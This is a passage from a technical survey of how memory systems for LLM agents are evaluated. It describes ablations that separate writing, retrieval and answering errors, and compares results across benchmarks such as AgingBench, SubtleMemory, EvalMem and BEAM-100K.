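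Software agents also lose some performance at this stage. Qin and colleagues' benchmark, PraxisMemBench, has sessions in which an assistant must remember both facts about a user and ways of doing things in the user's applications. With the correct memories supplied, the agent succeeded in 99.3% of the sessions that only asked questions about memory, 83.9% of those that required using tools, and 77.4% of those that required producing a document or other file. Evaluators should therefore publish Y(m, e) beside Y(m, g), because Y(m, e) is the better guide to which memory to install today and Y(m, g) helps decide whether the executor is worth improving.

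### When actions change the memory

In a question-answering test, every memory system reads the same history, which is complete before the first question. An agent that acts creates its own history, because its memory affects its next action, and what it observes after that action goes into memory. Suppose a coding agent with memory A recalls the right test command and finds a bug, while the same agent with memory B runs the wrong command and stores an error message. From then on, the two memory systems record different events. B's later failures may come from poor storage or from the bad action that left it with worse material to store, and an evaluator has no saved history that would be fair to give both systems.

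PraxisMemBench leaves this loop intact. Each simulated user has 25 sessions, and both the memory and the state of the applications carry over without correction. Qin and colleagues found that failures involving the link between a user's circumstances and the right procedure rose from 59.8% of all failures in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones. The larger share does not by itself show that these failures became more frequent, but it is what one would expect if small mistakes in organising the memory build up.

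The loop also makes each component's score depend on the other components. In *WorldGuide*, switching memory on raised task success by 5.77% and the measured accuracy of the plans by 7.49%, although the planner was the same. Each generated scene becomes the planner's next input, so better execution gives the planner better evidence. Replacing the planner with oracle actions raised task success by 5.49%. Adding the two task-success gains together would be wrong, because part of memory's contribution may have come through better planning.

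An evaluator can break the loop by starting every decision from the same recorded situation, as in ChainBench, or by freezing the memory store so that no session can change it. Both methods make the comparison cleaner, but neither can show whether an agent builds useful memory over time. Testing that requires letting the loop run and comparing whole sequences of tasks.

### The same agent with persistence on and off

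Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, run such sequences twice. The benchmark has 26 families of related tasks, with 204 episodes in total. Every episode starts in a fresh session, so an agent can carry something forward only by saving it. In a typical family, an early episode teaches the agent a rule, a procedure or a correction, and a later one requires it without repeating it. The evaluator runs the later episode once with access to everything the agent saved in that family and once without, and keeps the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. The result is the gap

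Δ = S(on) − S(off),

where each score S lies between 0 and 1. Control episodes test other explanations, for example by offering the agent an outdated memory or the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues accept a gap as evidence only when it is larger than the controls could account for.

With the agent framework Hermes, the gap ranged from 0.13 with the model MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 with GPT-5.4. The memory software was the same in both cases, but the model saved and searched memories as well as doing the task, so paired runs do not show how much of the value of retained experience comes from the memory system and how much comes from the model.

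Logs can show how an agent obtained its gain. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both had an overall gap of 0.13. Hermes gained on all four abilities tested, while nanobot gained 0.37 on using updated information but lost 0.06 on reusing procedures. In the logs, nanobot also followed the expected pattern of saving and reading less often than Hermes did, scoring 0.57 against 0.64. Xue and colleagues describe the paired runs as "a strong design control rather than a causal proof" and suggest deleting or corrupting a saved item to see whether the behaviour changes.

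Like any gain over a no-memory baseline, the gap also grows when the agent does worse without its memory. Xue and colleagues added a gate to Hermes that blocks certain answers until the agent has consulted its memory. The gap rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any version they tried. But the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, so the score without it must have fallen further, from 0.53 to about 0.38. Perhaps an agent that has to consult its memory does badly when there is nothing to find. Their full system, Hermes+, scored 0.66 with memory, the same as Hermes, and had a gap of 0.15. The gap varied between runs by 0.04 for Hermes and 0.06 for Hermes+, so the increase of 0.02 means little.

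### Instructions with no memory behind them

A memory product's instructions, such as an instruction to search past sessions before starting, might make the agent more careful or waste its time even if the memory store were empty. agent-memory-bench's *Memory for coding agents, graded by execution* describes a "protocol" condition that tests for this by giving the agent the full memory instructions but no memory. The difference between a product's score and the protocol score is what the memory adds beyond the instructions.

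The subtraction works only if both conditions use the same wording. The project's description is unclear on this point. According to the text, each product keeps the instructions its vendor ships, but the status table lists identical instructions for the two products in the approved run. If the wording differs between products, each one needs its own version of the protocol condition.

The benchmark's 34 coding tasks depend on facts from earlier sessions, such as a project's convention for time zones, and software tests determine whether the agent's code is correct. Each task comes with two reference solutions. The first is what a competent programmer would write without the recorded fact, and it must fail the tests. The second uses the fact and must pass. It serves as a gold executor because it shows that someone who knows the fact can complete the task.

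Other conditions help to locate a product's failures, as agent-memory-bench's *One neutral feed in. One executed artifact out* explains:

| Condition | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Bare | Only the code and the task |
| Placebo | Project-like text with no memory content |
| Static file | A well-kept page of project instructions, the main baseline |
| Protocol | Memory instructions with no memory |
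| Text search | All past transcripts as files that it can search by keyword |
| Product | A memory product that it searches for itself |
| Prefetch | Text that the benchmark retrieves with the product's search and adds to the prompt |

If the agent does better with prefetch than with the ordinary product, the store held useful information and the agent either did not search or searched badly. The benchmark freezes every store after loading the past sessions and withholds the products' writing tools, so the agent cannot save an answer in one session and retrieve it in the next. This prevents the agent's actions from changing its memory, but it also means the benchmark does not measure what a product would have learned during the tasks.

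As of 31 August 2026, agent-memory-bench had published no scores for any condition. Its developers also make recall, one of the two products in the test. They have committed to publishing results in which recall loses, and they invite the other vendors to check their configurations. The benchmark has a good set of controls but does not yet provide evidence about which product is better.

### An adviser with no stored memory

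Some memory systems include a second model that watches the agent and gives it reminders. A gain from such a system could come from the stored memory or from the second model's advice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remember When It Matters*, using 278 simulated customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ²-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served the customer, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 maintained a memory of the conversation and decided at each step whether to send a reminder. In one comparison run, Opus gave advice from the task description and recent messages, without stored memory.

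| | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All tasks | Average of the three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| With adviser, no stored memory | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| With full memory agent | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Over all tasks, the full memory agent gained 6.2 points and the adviser without memory gained 5.8. The full agent succeeded in 170 conversations and the adviser in 169. Wu and colleagues prefer the average of the three domains, where the full agent leads by 3.3 points, and conclude that advice alone is less reliable. That average gives the 50 airline conversations as much weight as the 114 in telecom. Compared with the adviser without memory, the full agent succeeded in eight more conversations in airline and three more in retail, but ten fewer in telecom.

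The airline result fits the paper's account of what memory does. In one conversation, a customer claimed Gold status after the records had shown an ordinary membership, and a reminder stopped Sonnet from paying compensation based on that claim. But each conversation was run only once, and the effects point in opposite directions, so the experiment gives little support for the idea that stored memory caused the overall gain. Much of the gain may have come from a stronger model helping a weaker one. Opus, serving the customers without a memory agent, succeeded in 66.2% of the conversations, more than Sonnet achieved with any of this help.

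## Supplying the correct evidence at each stage

A gold executor replaces only an agent's last step. Evaluators can also do the reverse, keeping the answerer and giving it the correct evidence. LongMemEval's evidence-only variant does this by bypassing storage and retrieval together. If an agent's score then rises, its answerer had been missing evidence, but the memory system may have failed either to store that evidence or to retrieve it. An extra run that corrects only one of these stages helps to tell the two failures apart.

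### Three runs and the gaps between them

The evaluator asks the same questions three times, with the same answerer, prompt and judge:

1. Normal operation: the system writes, searches and answers as usual.
2. Correct retrieval: the store stays as it is, but the evaluator picks out the stored items that bear on the question and gives them to the answerer.
3. Gold evidence: the evaluator bypasses the store and supplies the passages of the original history that the benchmark marks as sufficient.

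If the three scores are Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, in percent, then

- the retrieval gap is Y₂ − Y₁,
- the writing gap is Y₃ − Y₂, and
- the remaining answering error is 100 − Y₃.

Suppose a system scores 55% in normal operation, 68% with correct retrieval and 82% with gold evidence. Its retrieval gap is 13 points, its writing gap is 14 points and its answering error is 18 points. Better search over the existing memory store would be unlikely to raise the score much above 68%, and even with an ideal memory, the current answering model would still answer 18 of every 100 questions incorrectly.

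The three figures add up to 45 points, the full gap between 55% and 100%. This total is no evidence that the split is right, because each middle score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum would be 45 whatever those scores were.

### Gold evidence with wrong answers in it

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses this sequence in AgingBench, a benchmark of how memory deteriorates as sessions accumulate. A program plants facts in generated histories, most of them 50 sessions long, and adds competing facts later. In one history, the user gives their library membership number as 46912 in an early session, then mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's in later ones. Because the program places each fact, it can assemble the evidence for every question and grade the answers by rule.

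The gold evidence for the library question includes the relatives' numbers as well as the user's, and doesn't mark which is correct. An ideal search for library membership numbers would return all of them, and the answerer would have to work out which belongs to the user. If the third run supplied only the correct number, the score would rise partly because the answerer no longer had to choose, and that rise would count towards the writing gap. Zhu and colleagues measure the difficulty of the choice separately, in a further run that supplies only the correct facts.

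The evaluator also supplies the evidence through the system's usual channel, because pasting it into the prompt of an agent that normally searches would change the answering procedure as well as the evidence. An agent that normally searches still writes its queries, but the search tool returns the chosen items regardless of the query. If the memory normally sits in the prompt, the chosen items replace it. When the whole memory is in the prompt, there is no search to correct, so the evaluator skips the second run. The evaluator can then measure only a joint gap, Y₃ − Y₁, and has to split it by checking whether each answer is in the memory text.

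One question shows what the runs can reveal. A user asks which banking service their budget app works with. The app is PennyTrack and the service is ZephyrBank, but someone called Alex has a similar app that works with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems led GPT-6 Luna to answer StarlingBank:

- Raw-history retrieval had found both banks but not the message saying that the other app was Alex's. Correct retrieval fixed this answer, and those of LightMem and MemoryOS.
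- Mem0 had stored a note about StarlingBank that began with "It" and never said what "it" was, and no note linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Correct retrieval did not help. Only the original messages did.
- Two systems that keep a running summary had dropped ZephyrBank altogether.

The same wrong answer therefore calls for better search in three systems and better writing in the other three.

Raw-history retrieval also provides a way to check the test. Its store contains every message, so the second and third runs supply the same evidence and its writing gap should be zero. A gap clearly different from zero would mean something was wrong with the procedure.

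With clean gold evidence, GPT-6 Luna's answering error after 50 sessions was only 2–3% for each of six memory systems. Most failures in normal operation must therefore have come from what reached the model. But the questions are direct requests for a name or a number, and Zhu and colleagues treat the error as a lower bound.

### Similar scores, different weak points

*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) applies the three settings to 1,522 questions that depend on several related memories, which may complement each other, differ in a small but important way, or contradict each other. The gold run supplies the original sessions, and the correct-retrieval run supplies what the system wrote from those sessions. GPT-5.4 answers 85.4% of the questions correctly with the original sessions.

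Wang and colleagues report the steps as success rates instead of gaps. The preservation rate is the share of questions answered correctly with gold evidence that are still answered correctly with correct retrieval. The retrieval rate is the share of questions correct in both of those runs that are also correct in normal operation. Multiplying the two rates together and then by 85.4%, the share answered correctly with gold evidence, gives the share answered correctly in all three runs, shown in the last column below.

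| Memory system | Normal operation | Preservation rate | Retrieval rate | Correct in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 70.0% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 64.5% |
| Mem0 | 69.0% | 87.4% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| EverMemOS | 68.1% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 62.7% |
| OpenClaw's own memory | 62.5% | 91.5% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| MemoBase | 32.1% | 39.1% | 75.6% | 25.2% |
| MetaClaw | 20.3% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 10.1% |

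A-Mem and EverMemOS score two points apart in normal operation, but A-Mem preserves more evidence and EverMemOS finds more of what it stores. MemoBase finds its stored evidence about as reliably as OpenClaw does, so its much lower score comes mainly from the writing stage. A-Mem and OpenClaw preserve the most evidence. Both keep the original sessions alongside their processed memories, which Wang and colleagues suggest is the reason.

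The last column is 5 to 10 points lower than the first, so some questions answered correctly in normal operation were answered wrongly in at least one of the other two runs. If better evidence could only help, the two columns would be equal. The gap is much larger for contradictory memories when OpenClaw uses Mem0 as a plug-in. That combination answers 45.6% of these questions correctly in normal operation, but only about 15% in all three runs. On roughly three questions in ten, it was right with its ordinary evidence and wrong in at least one run with supposedly better evidence. Some of this may be random variation. Also, the right response to a contradiction is to recognise the uncertainty, and an agent might have done so in normal operation simply because it had found little evidence.

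The answering error depends on the model and its prompt as much as on the questions. Given the original sessions, GPT-5.4 handled 68.7% of contradictory cases correctly, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B handled only 41.6%. In a trial on one of the ten histories, more explicit instructions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on such cases from 63.9% to 80.6%.

### Finding out what the store contains

The correct-retrieval run depends on the evaluator finding the right items in a store that the evaluator didn't build. AgingBench looks for items that contain the relevant names and numbers, which could miss a paraphrase. SubtleMemory traces which items came from the relevant sessions, which could miss the same information stored from another session. An item can also contain the right word without the needed evidence. For example, Mem0's store contained "ZephyrBank" in a note that the user had asked where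 the bank was based.

*EvalMem* (2026) describes a different procedure, which looks inside the pipeline instead of comparing three scores. For each question, three checks run in parallel:

| Check | What the evaluator asks | How the evaluator finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Does the store contain the needed fact? | A separate search of the store, then a model's judgement |
| Retrieval | Did the system's own search return it in usable form? | A model's judgement of the retrieved text |
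| Generation | Can the answerer answer from gold evidence? | A new answer from that evidence |

A wrong answer can receive defect labels from several stages, but if the fact is not in the store, the failure to retrieve it does not count as a second defect.

Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini answering, retrieval defects contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, encoding defects on 7.7% and generation defects on 6.5%. These rates add up to 36.3%, but only 31.9% of the answers were wrong, so some must have had defects at more than one stage. Retrieval defects were also the most common on LongMemEval-S and on a third benchmark, in which the facts change during the conversation.

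The retrieval category, though, includes cases where the evidence reached the answering model but ranked below fifth place (3.8%) or made up less than a fifth of the retrieved text (4.4%). Others might call these answering failures, because a better model could have answered correctly. Failures to return a stored fact at all account for 12.0%, still more than either of the other stages. The procedure gives no label to a wrong answer when the search returned the fact prominently and the model can answer from gold evidence. The sequence of runs would count that error in the retrieval gap if correct retrieval fixed the answer.

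The labels change little when the checks are rerun. *EvalMem* reports that across five reruns on the same saved answers, the rate for each stage had a standard deviation of at most 0.25 points. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all runs agree, was between 0.89 and 0.94.

Repeatable labels can still be wrong. In a test of the encoding check on 1,540 questions whose evidence was known to be in the store, an ordinary search using only the question missed that evidence 29.8% of the time. Each miss would have caused a stored fact to be labelled a writing failure, and reruns would have produced much the same errors. Searching repeatedly, in several ways and with the gold evidence as a guide, cut the misses to 4.4%. Most of the improvement came from using the gold evidence. The memory system could not use it, but the evaluator can because the check is meant to find out what the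 store contains.

### Evidence retrieved, answer still wrong

It takes less work to count how much of the labelled evidence reaches the answerer and compare that with accuracy. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for six systems on LoCoMo in *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency*, using GPT-5.4-mini as the answerer and a diagnostic method they call MemPath.

| Memory system | Labelled evidence in the prompt | Accuracy |
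|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 25.93% | 29.61% |
| EverMemOS | 75.96% | 80.19% |
| MIRIX | 78.77% | 83.51% |
| Mem0 | 90.17% | 80.39% |
| Mnemis | 95.85% | 85.26% |
| ReadAgent | 99.87% | 74.48% |

MemoryBank fails to retrieve about three-quarters of the evidence. Mnemis's prompts are missing only about 4% of the labelled evidence, yet 15% of its answers are wrong, so many of its errors probably happen after retrieval.

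ReadAgent got a quarter of the answers wrong even though it nominally had 99.87% of the evidence. That figure is misleading because ReadAgent works with short summaries of pages and opens only two or three pages in full, so a source can be in its prompt without the detail that the question needs. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 250 questions and listed everything each answer required, ReadAgent had complete support for only 103 (41.2%). Those questions are not a random sample, but the result is enough to make ReadAgent a doubtful case of good retrieval and bad answering.

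They also took wrong answers from all six systems and gave the answerer reviewed evidence instead of the retrieved text. This corrected 404 of 869 answers, or 46.5%. The other 465 stayed wrong even though the answerer no longer depended on retrieval. This is consistent with AgingBench's answering error of 2–3%, which covers all questions. The questions here were ones that an agent had already failed, and the model and benchmark were different.

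The wording of a wrong answer is a poor guide to which stage failed. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models and seven memory agents on conversations that contain images. Some questions require counting or adding up things from several sessions, and in conversations of 128,000 tokens, 73% of the errors on these questions looked like faulty reasoning. But when the models received only the sessions they needed, accuracy rose to 90–100%. The models had been reasoning correctly about the wrong set of sessions, so a team that sorted errors by reading the answers would have mistakenly tried to improve the models' arithmetic.

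Four of the memory agents accept only text, so Ren and colleagues gave them automatic captions in place of the images. Some of the loss for these agents therefore occurred before the memory system did anything. If a caption left out a detail, no improvement in writing or retrieval could recover it. If the gold run used the original images, the writing gap would include that loss, even though the system never received the detail.

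### Why the gaps are not separate causes

The size of each gap depends on the order of replacement. In the invented example, gold evidence raised the number of correct answers per 100 questions from 55 to 82. Suppose the 27 questions gained were of these kinds:

| What fixes the answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct retrieval alone | 13 |
| Correct writing alone | 5 |
| Only both together | 9 |

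Replacing retrieval first gives a retrieval gap of 13 and a writing gap of 5 + 9 = 14. If the evaluator could instead start by pairing a perfect store with the system's own search, the writing gap would be 5 and the retrieval gap 13 + 9 = 22. The nine questions that need both repairs count toward the gap of whichever stage the evaluator replaces second. This is an interaction like the one between memory and answerer. The usual three runs cannot reveal it because none of them combines a perfect store with the system's own search.

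Gold evidence also makes the answerer's job easier than it is in practice, because it is short and has little irrelevant text around it. With no memory system involved, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 94.3% of Ren and colleagues' single-fact questions when it received the facts and images directly, 69.5% when they were in a conversation of 32,000 tokens, and 60.2% when they were in one of 128,000.

Zhu and colleagues measured this effect for memory systems by mixing the gold messages into the text each system normally gives the answerer. After 50 sessions, the answering error rose from 2% to 20% with Mem0's text and to between 8% and 14% with four other systems' text, but stayed at 2% with raw-history retrieval. The amount of extra text therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Text that a system had extracted or rewritten caused errors that raw messages did not, perhaps because of notes like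 the one about StarlingBank. Mem0's additional 18 points could be classed as answering error, because the model had the right evidence, or as writing error, because badly written notes misled it.

The evidence labels may also be incomplete. In Liu and colleagues' results, MIRIX, EverMemOS and MemoryBank all have higher accuracy than evidence coverage, so some answers probably rely on unlabelled passages or need only part of the labelled evidence. Adding the reviewed evidence to the original retrieved text corrected 476 wrong answers, compared with 404 for the reviewed evidence alone. This suggests that the original text sometimes contained useful information that the labels had missed, although the two runs may not have covered exactly the same cases, and the combination did worse for MIRIX. When labels are incomplete, Y₃ is too low, which inflates the answering error and shrinks the writing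 gap.

An evaluator can check the evidence labels by asking a strong model each question twice, once with the labelled evidence and once with no history. On the 815 SubtleMemory questions that do not concern the user personally, GPT-5.4 scored 95.46% with the evidence and 1.23% without it, so the labels are mostly sufficient and the answers are hard to guess. Very small answering error rates should still be treated cautiously, because flawed questions could account for them. A model-based audit of AgingBench flagged 3.7% of its questions as ambiguous, badly supported or otherwise flawed, which is more than the 2–3% of answers that were wrong with clean evidence.

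Zhu and colleagues present the runs as a way to find a candidate stage for repair and write that they "do not claim unique causal identification". If better evidence clearly lowers a score, they report an anomaly instead of assigning that stage a negative value.

A large gap also doesn't mean that a realistic repair will produce a large gain. *EvalMem* found that retrieval was the most common weak point and built a search-friendly index from each system's own stored memories. On LoCoMo, where the original defect rate was 22.1%, the index reduced retrieval defects by 3.2 points on average and raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The gain was 4.6 points for GAM, which had one of the highest rates of retrieval defects, and 0.3 for TiMem, which had the lowest.

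## Changing only what is written to memory

When gold evidence corrects an agent's answers and correct retrieval does not, the writing stage has lost something the answerer needed. The cause may be the model that wrote the memories, the rule for updating them, or the decision to rewrite the history at all. In a write-side ablation, the evaluator changes one of these and leaves the search and the answering alone. There are four main versions:

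| Change to the writing | What must stay the same | What a difference in score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Any search of the original history, the answering model and its prompt | What writing adds to this particular agent |
| Store the raw history instead of extracted memories | Search method, limit on returned text, answering model and prompt | Whether rewriting the history beats leaving it alone |
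| Have another model write | Writing prompts, embedding model, search and answerer | How much the design depends on its writer |
| Use another update rule or schedule | Writing model, history, questions, search and answerer | The effect of the rule or the schedule |

Changing what is stored always changes the text a search returns, so the evaluator can only keep the search procedure the same. The evaluator has to rebuild the index with the same embedding model after every change. Wang's comparison of Mem0 with raw-history retrieval used two embedding models, so it could not isolate the effect of what was written to memory.

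### Raw history in place of extracted memories

Zhou and colleagues compared six memory systems with raw-history retrieval. Mem0, LightMem and SimpleMem store short extracted facts. HyperMem groups its facts into episodes and topics, A-Mem turns each message into a note with keywords and links, and MemoryBank stores message pairs along with summaries of each session. The raw baselines store every message, only the user's messages, or message pairs. Qwen3-30B wrote the memories and answered the questions.

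The table below combines several of their experiments. "Native" means each system used its own search and, if it had one, its own answer prompt.

| What the store holds | LongMemEval-S, native | BEAM-100K, native | BEAM-100K, GPT-4o mini writes | BEAM-100K, correct items supplied | Writing time per LongMemEval-S history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 78.0% | 56.2% | – | 77.7% | None |
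| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 8 minutes |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% | 28.8% | 78.8% | 215 minutes |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 68.5% | 6 minutes |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 62.1% | 24 minutes |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 59.1% | 42 minutes |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 34.7% | 55.0% | 88 minutes |

No memory system in its native configuration beat the strongest raw-history baseline on either benchmark. The baseline had a large lead of 14 points on LongMemEval-S. It led MemoryBank by only 2.3 points on BEAM-100K, which could be due to chance because the test used 400 questions about just 20 conversations.

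The native comparison varies search, amount of text and prompts as well as what is written to memory, so it is not a write-side ablation. Zhou and colleagues' controlled experiment comes closer. It left every store unchanged across the 64 combinations of search method and text limit, although some parts of each system's own search stayed in place, such as following links between notes in A-Mem. Raw history also led overall in this experiment. With a Qwen embedding model and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best raw baseline scored 57.7% on BEAM-100K and the best memory system scored 54.4%.

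Zhou and colleagues then compared the best raw-history baseline with the best memory system on each type of question. This slightly favours the memory systems, since there are six of them and three baselines. Raw history still led on two types of question that memory systems are built largely to handle. It led by 9.7 points on updated facts in LongMemEval-S, and on questions that combine sessions it led by 5.0 points in LongMemEval-S and 10.1 in BEAM-100K.

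The memory systems' clearest advantage was on questions that the history cannot answer. The best system led by 6.7 points (two questions) on LongMemEval-S and by 15 points (six questions) on BEAM-100K. The larger lead was HyperMem's, although its store supported fewer correct answers than any other system's. An agent that finds little may decline to answer more readily, so this lead is weak evidence of good memory.

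Extracted memories also did better against raw history when the answering model was small or the token limit was tight. On LongMemEval-S, a memory system led at every token limit when Qwen3-1.7B answered, but only at the tightest limit, 200 tokens, when larger models answered. On BEAM-100K, raw history led in almost every combination of answering model and token limit.

### What the store kept and how the system searched it

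Poor search can also make a good store score low. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues ran the correct-retrieval test on BEAM-100K, supplying every stored item that came from the messages labelled as supporting an answer. The fifth column of the table shows the results.

A-Mem's store was about as good as the raw history. It supported 78.8% accuracy, against 33.5% in native use and about 57% in the best of the 64 controlled settings. Most of A-Mem's shortfall in native use therefore had nothing to do with what it wrote to memory. One likely cause is that A-Mem natively used about 27,000 tokens per question for answering, with a model that scored only 24.4% when given nearly the whole history.

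Mem0 and HyperMem, by contrast, reached only 59.1% and 55.0% even with the correct items, so better search could not bring them level with the raw history's 77.7%. On updated facts, accuracy was 32.5% with Mem0's items and 72.5% with the raw messages, even though Mem0 has a step for updating old memories. These figures may somewhat understate how well HyperMem and SimpleMem store information, because their items can be traced only to a whole session or a block of 20 messages, so the "correct" items include a good deal of irrelevant material.

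### Switching the writing off

One result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents the Unified Memory Agent (UMA), a four-billion-parameter model. As it reads a history, UMA adds, revises and deletes titled entries in a memory bank. When a question arrives, it can look up those entries and search the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained UMA by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward for writing to memory was the average success of the answers that later relied on it.

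Across 13 tests, UMA scored 75.9% on average. Without memory maintenance, relying only on search when a question arrived, it scored 62.6%, a loss of 13.3 points. The individual tests vary a great deal:

| Test | Full UMA | No writing | No search of the original text | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Fine | 75.0% | 28.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% |
| MSC | 66.2% | 27.4% | 62.2% | 54.6% |
| PubMed-RCT | 67.2% | 47.4% | 36.3% | 51.2% |
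| LongMemEval | 51.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% | 59.6% |
| LoCoMo | 46.6% | 44.2% | 40.6% | 54.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 75.9% | 62.6% | 57.7% | 53.5% |

On LongMemEval, which both studies used, turning off memory writing lowered UMA's score by only 2.8 points, and plain retrieval beat the full system by 8.0 points, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. Half of UMA's average loss comes from two of the 13 tests, TREC-Fine and MSC. Without them, the average loss is 7.9 points.

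In TREC-Fine, the agent sorts questions into detailed categories after reading a long list of labelled examples. Writing may help because the agent can collect the rules for each category in one place, while a search returns scattered examples. However, all 100 test questions share one history, so the 47-point loss was measured on a single memory bank. On MSC, which has questions about details from chats, UMA without writing scored 27 points below plain retrieval, even though both use the same underlying model and can search the same text. Much of its loss on MSC therefore probably reflects poor searching.

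The two studies also differ in how they use memories. Zhou and colleagues replaced the raw history with memories, while UMA adds memories to a raw history that it can still search. On LongMemEval, removing the original text lowered UMA's score by 15.8 points, far more than removing memory writing did. That drop may be somewhat inflated because the agent had learned to use a search tool that was no longer available. Even so, an agent can benefit from written memories but do badly when they are all it has.

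Another difference is that Zhou and colleagues' systems write by following prompts, while UMA was trained to write what would help it answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained writing and answering separately, the average fell by 11.2 points. Some of the value of UMA's memories may therefore depend on training the two together.

This also makes the ablation harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the same trained weights answered with and without the writing stage. They say that training improved both versions, which suggests that they trained each one separately. If so, the answering model changed along with the memory.

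Their results before training avoid this problem, since the same untrained model answers in both conditions. Writing raised its average by 17.5 points, from 42.2% to 59.7%. But plain retrieval with the same model averaged 53.5%, only 6.2 points lower than with writing. The untrained agent had to choose its own searches and chose them badly. On Banking77, a test of sorting customers' requests, it scored 26% without writing, against 80% for plain retrieval. Switching off writing shows how much this agent loses without it, but its developers would also need a good raw-history baseline to show that writing is worthwhile.

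The purpose of writing to memory is clearer when no single message contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues created Ledger-QA, in which a user reports purchases over many sessions and then asks for totals, such as all spending on dining between January and March. With 500 sessions, plain retrieval answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, while a version of UMA trained on this task answered 25.0%. Part of that gap comes from the training, but writing also helped. Across all history lengths, the model without this training averaged 30.5% with writing and 12.0% without it.

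### A different writing model

On BEAM-100K, Zhou and colleagues replaced Qwen3-30B with GPT-4o mini as the model that writes to memory and left search and answering unchanged. Mem0 gained 11.5 points, which took it from well behind MemoryBank to almost level with it. The other five systems' scores changed by between −5.4 and +2.8 points. None overtook the raw-history baseline.

Qwen3-30B wrote all the memories in the test with correct items supplied. Given the Mem0 result, Mem0's score of 59.1% in that test may reflect a poor match between its writing prompts and Qwen3-30B. Its design might preserve more if a different model wrote the memories.

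*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) reports a similar gain. Eywa stores the user's original messages, has a model extract facts from them, and rejects facts that the messages do not support. Its search makes no model calls. On LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions, Qwen3 32B scored 69.09% when it answered from memories it had written itself and 79.68% with memories written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Question type | Qwen's own memories | Sonnet's memories | Extra correct answers |
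|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop (282) | 57.1% | 84.0% | 76 |
| Temporal (321) | 68.9% | 79.8% | 35 |
| Open-domain (96) | 30.2% | 41.7% | 11 |
| Single-hop (841) | 77.7% | 82.5% | 41 |
| All (1,540) | 69.1% | 79.7% | 163 |

The scoring procedure may have changed between the two runs. Joshi labels the first "dashboard reviewed state" and the second "reviewed QA pass", and neither run used GPT-4o, the judge for the paper's main results. More lenient scoring in the second run could account for some of the 10.6 points. It explains the pattern across question types less well, because leniency should also have helped single-hop answers, which improved by only five points. Multi-hop answers improved by 27 points, as expected if Qwen's memories often lacked one of several necessary facts. Having one judge regrade both saved sets of answers could settle the question.

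Part of the gain may also come from giving Qwen more text, if Eywa returned longer results from Sonnet's memories. It returned an average of 3,177 tokens per question when Qwen both wrote and answered, and 4,257 when Sonnet did both. A fixed token limit would show how much of the gain depends on length, although some of that part should still count as a memory gain if the results were longer because the writer recorded more useful facts.

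When Sonnet both wrote the memories and answered the questions, Eywa scored 90.19%, 21.1 points above Qwen's 69.09%. That gap can't be reliably split into 10.6 points from better writing and 10.5 from better answering, because GPT-4o graded the Sonnet run and nobody tested Sonnet answering from Qwen's memories. An evaluator would need that test to measure the interaction between writing and answering.

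These effects are much larger than in ContextFact, where five writing models produced scores within two points of each other. One reason may be that Eywa checks extracted facts and removes those that a weaker model has worded loosely or given a changed number, leaving fewer facts in the store. An evaluator cannot assume that the choice of writing model matters little in one system because it mattered little in another.

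### Three sweeps on one benchmark

In *SocialMemBench*, Owolabi (2026) varied the answering model, the number of retrieved items and the writing model on a single benchmark. The benchmark has 1,031 questions about invented group chats among 4 to 30 people, such as who objected to a group decision. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini answered from ten retrieved items. Four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.346 for retrieval from the raw messages and 0.370 for the full conversation.

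Owolabi ran the sweeps on 174 questions about 15 of the groups. The stored memories stayed the same while the answering model or the number of items changed:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini, 10 items | GPT-4o-mini, 3 items | GPT-4o, 10 items | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.402 | – | 0.465 | 0.384 |
| Raw messages | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.395 | 0.347 |
| Subject-Mem | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.345 | 0.364 |
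| Graphiti | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| LangMem | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.262 | 0.234 |
| Mem0 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.172 | 0.137 |
| Cognee | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.083 |

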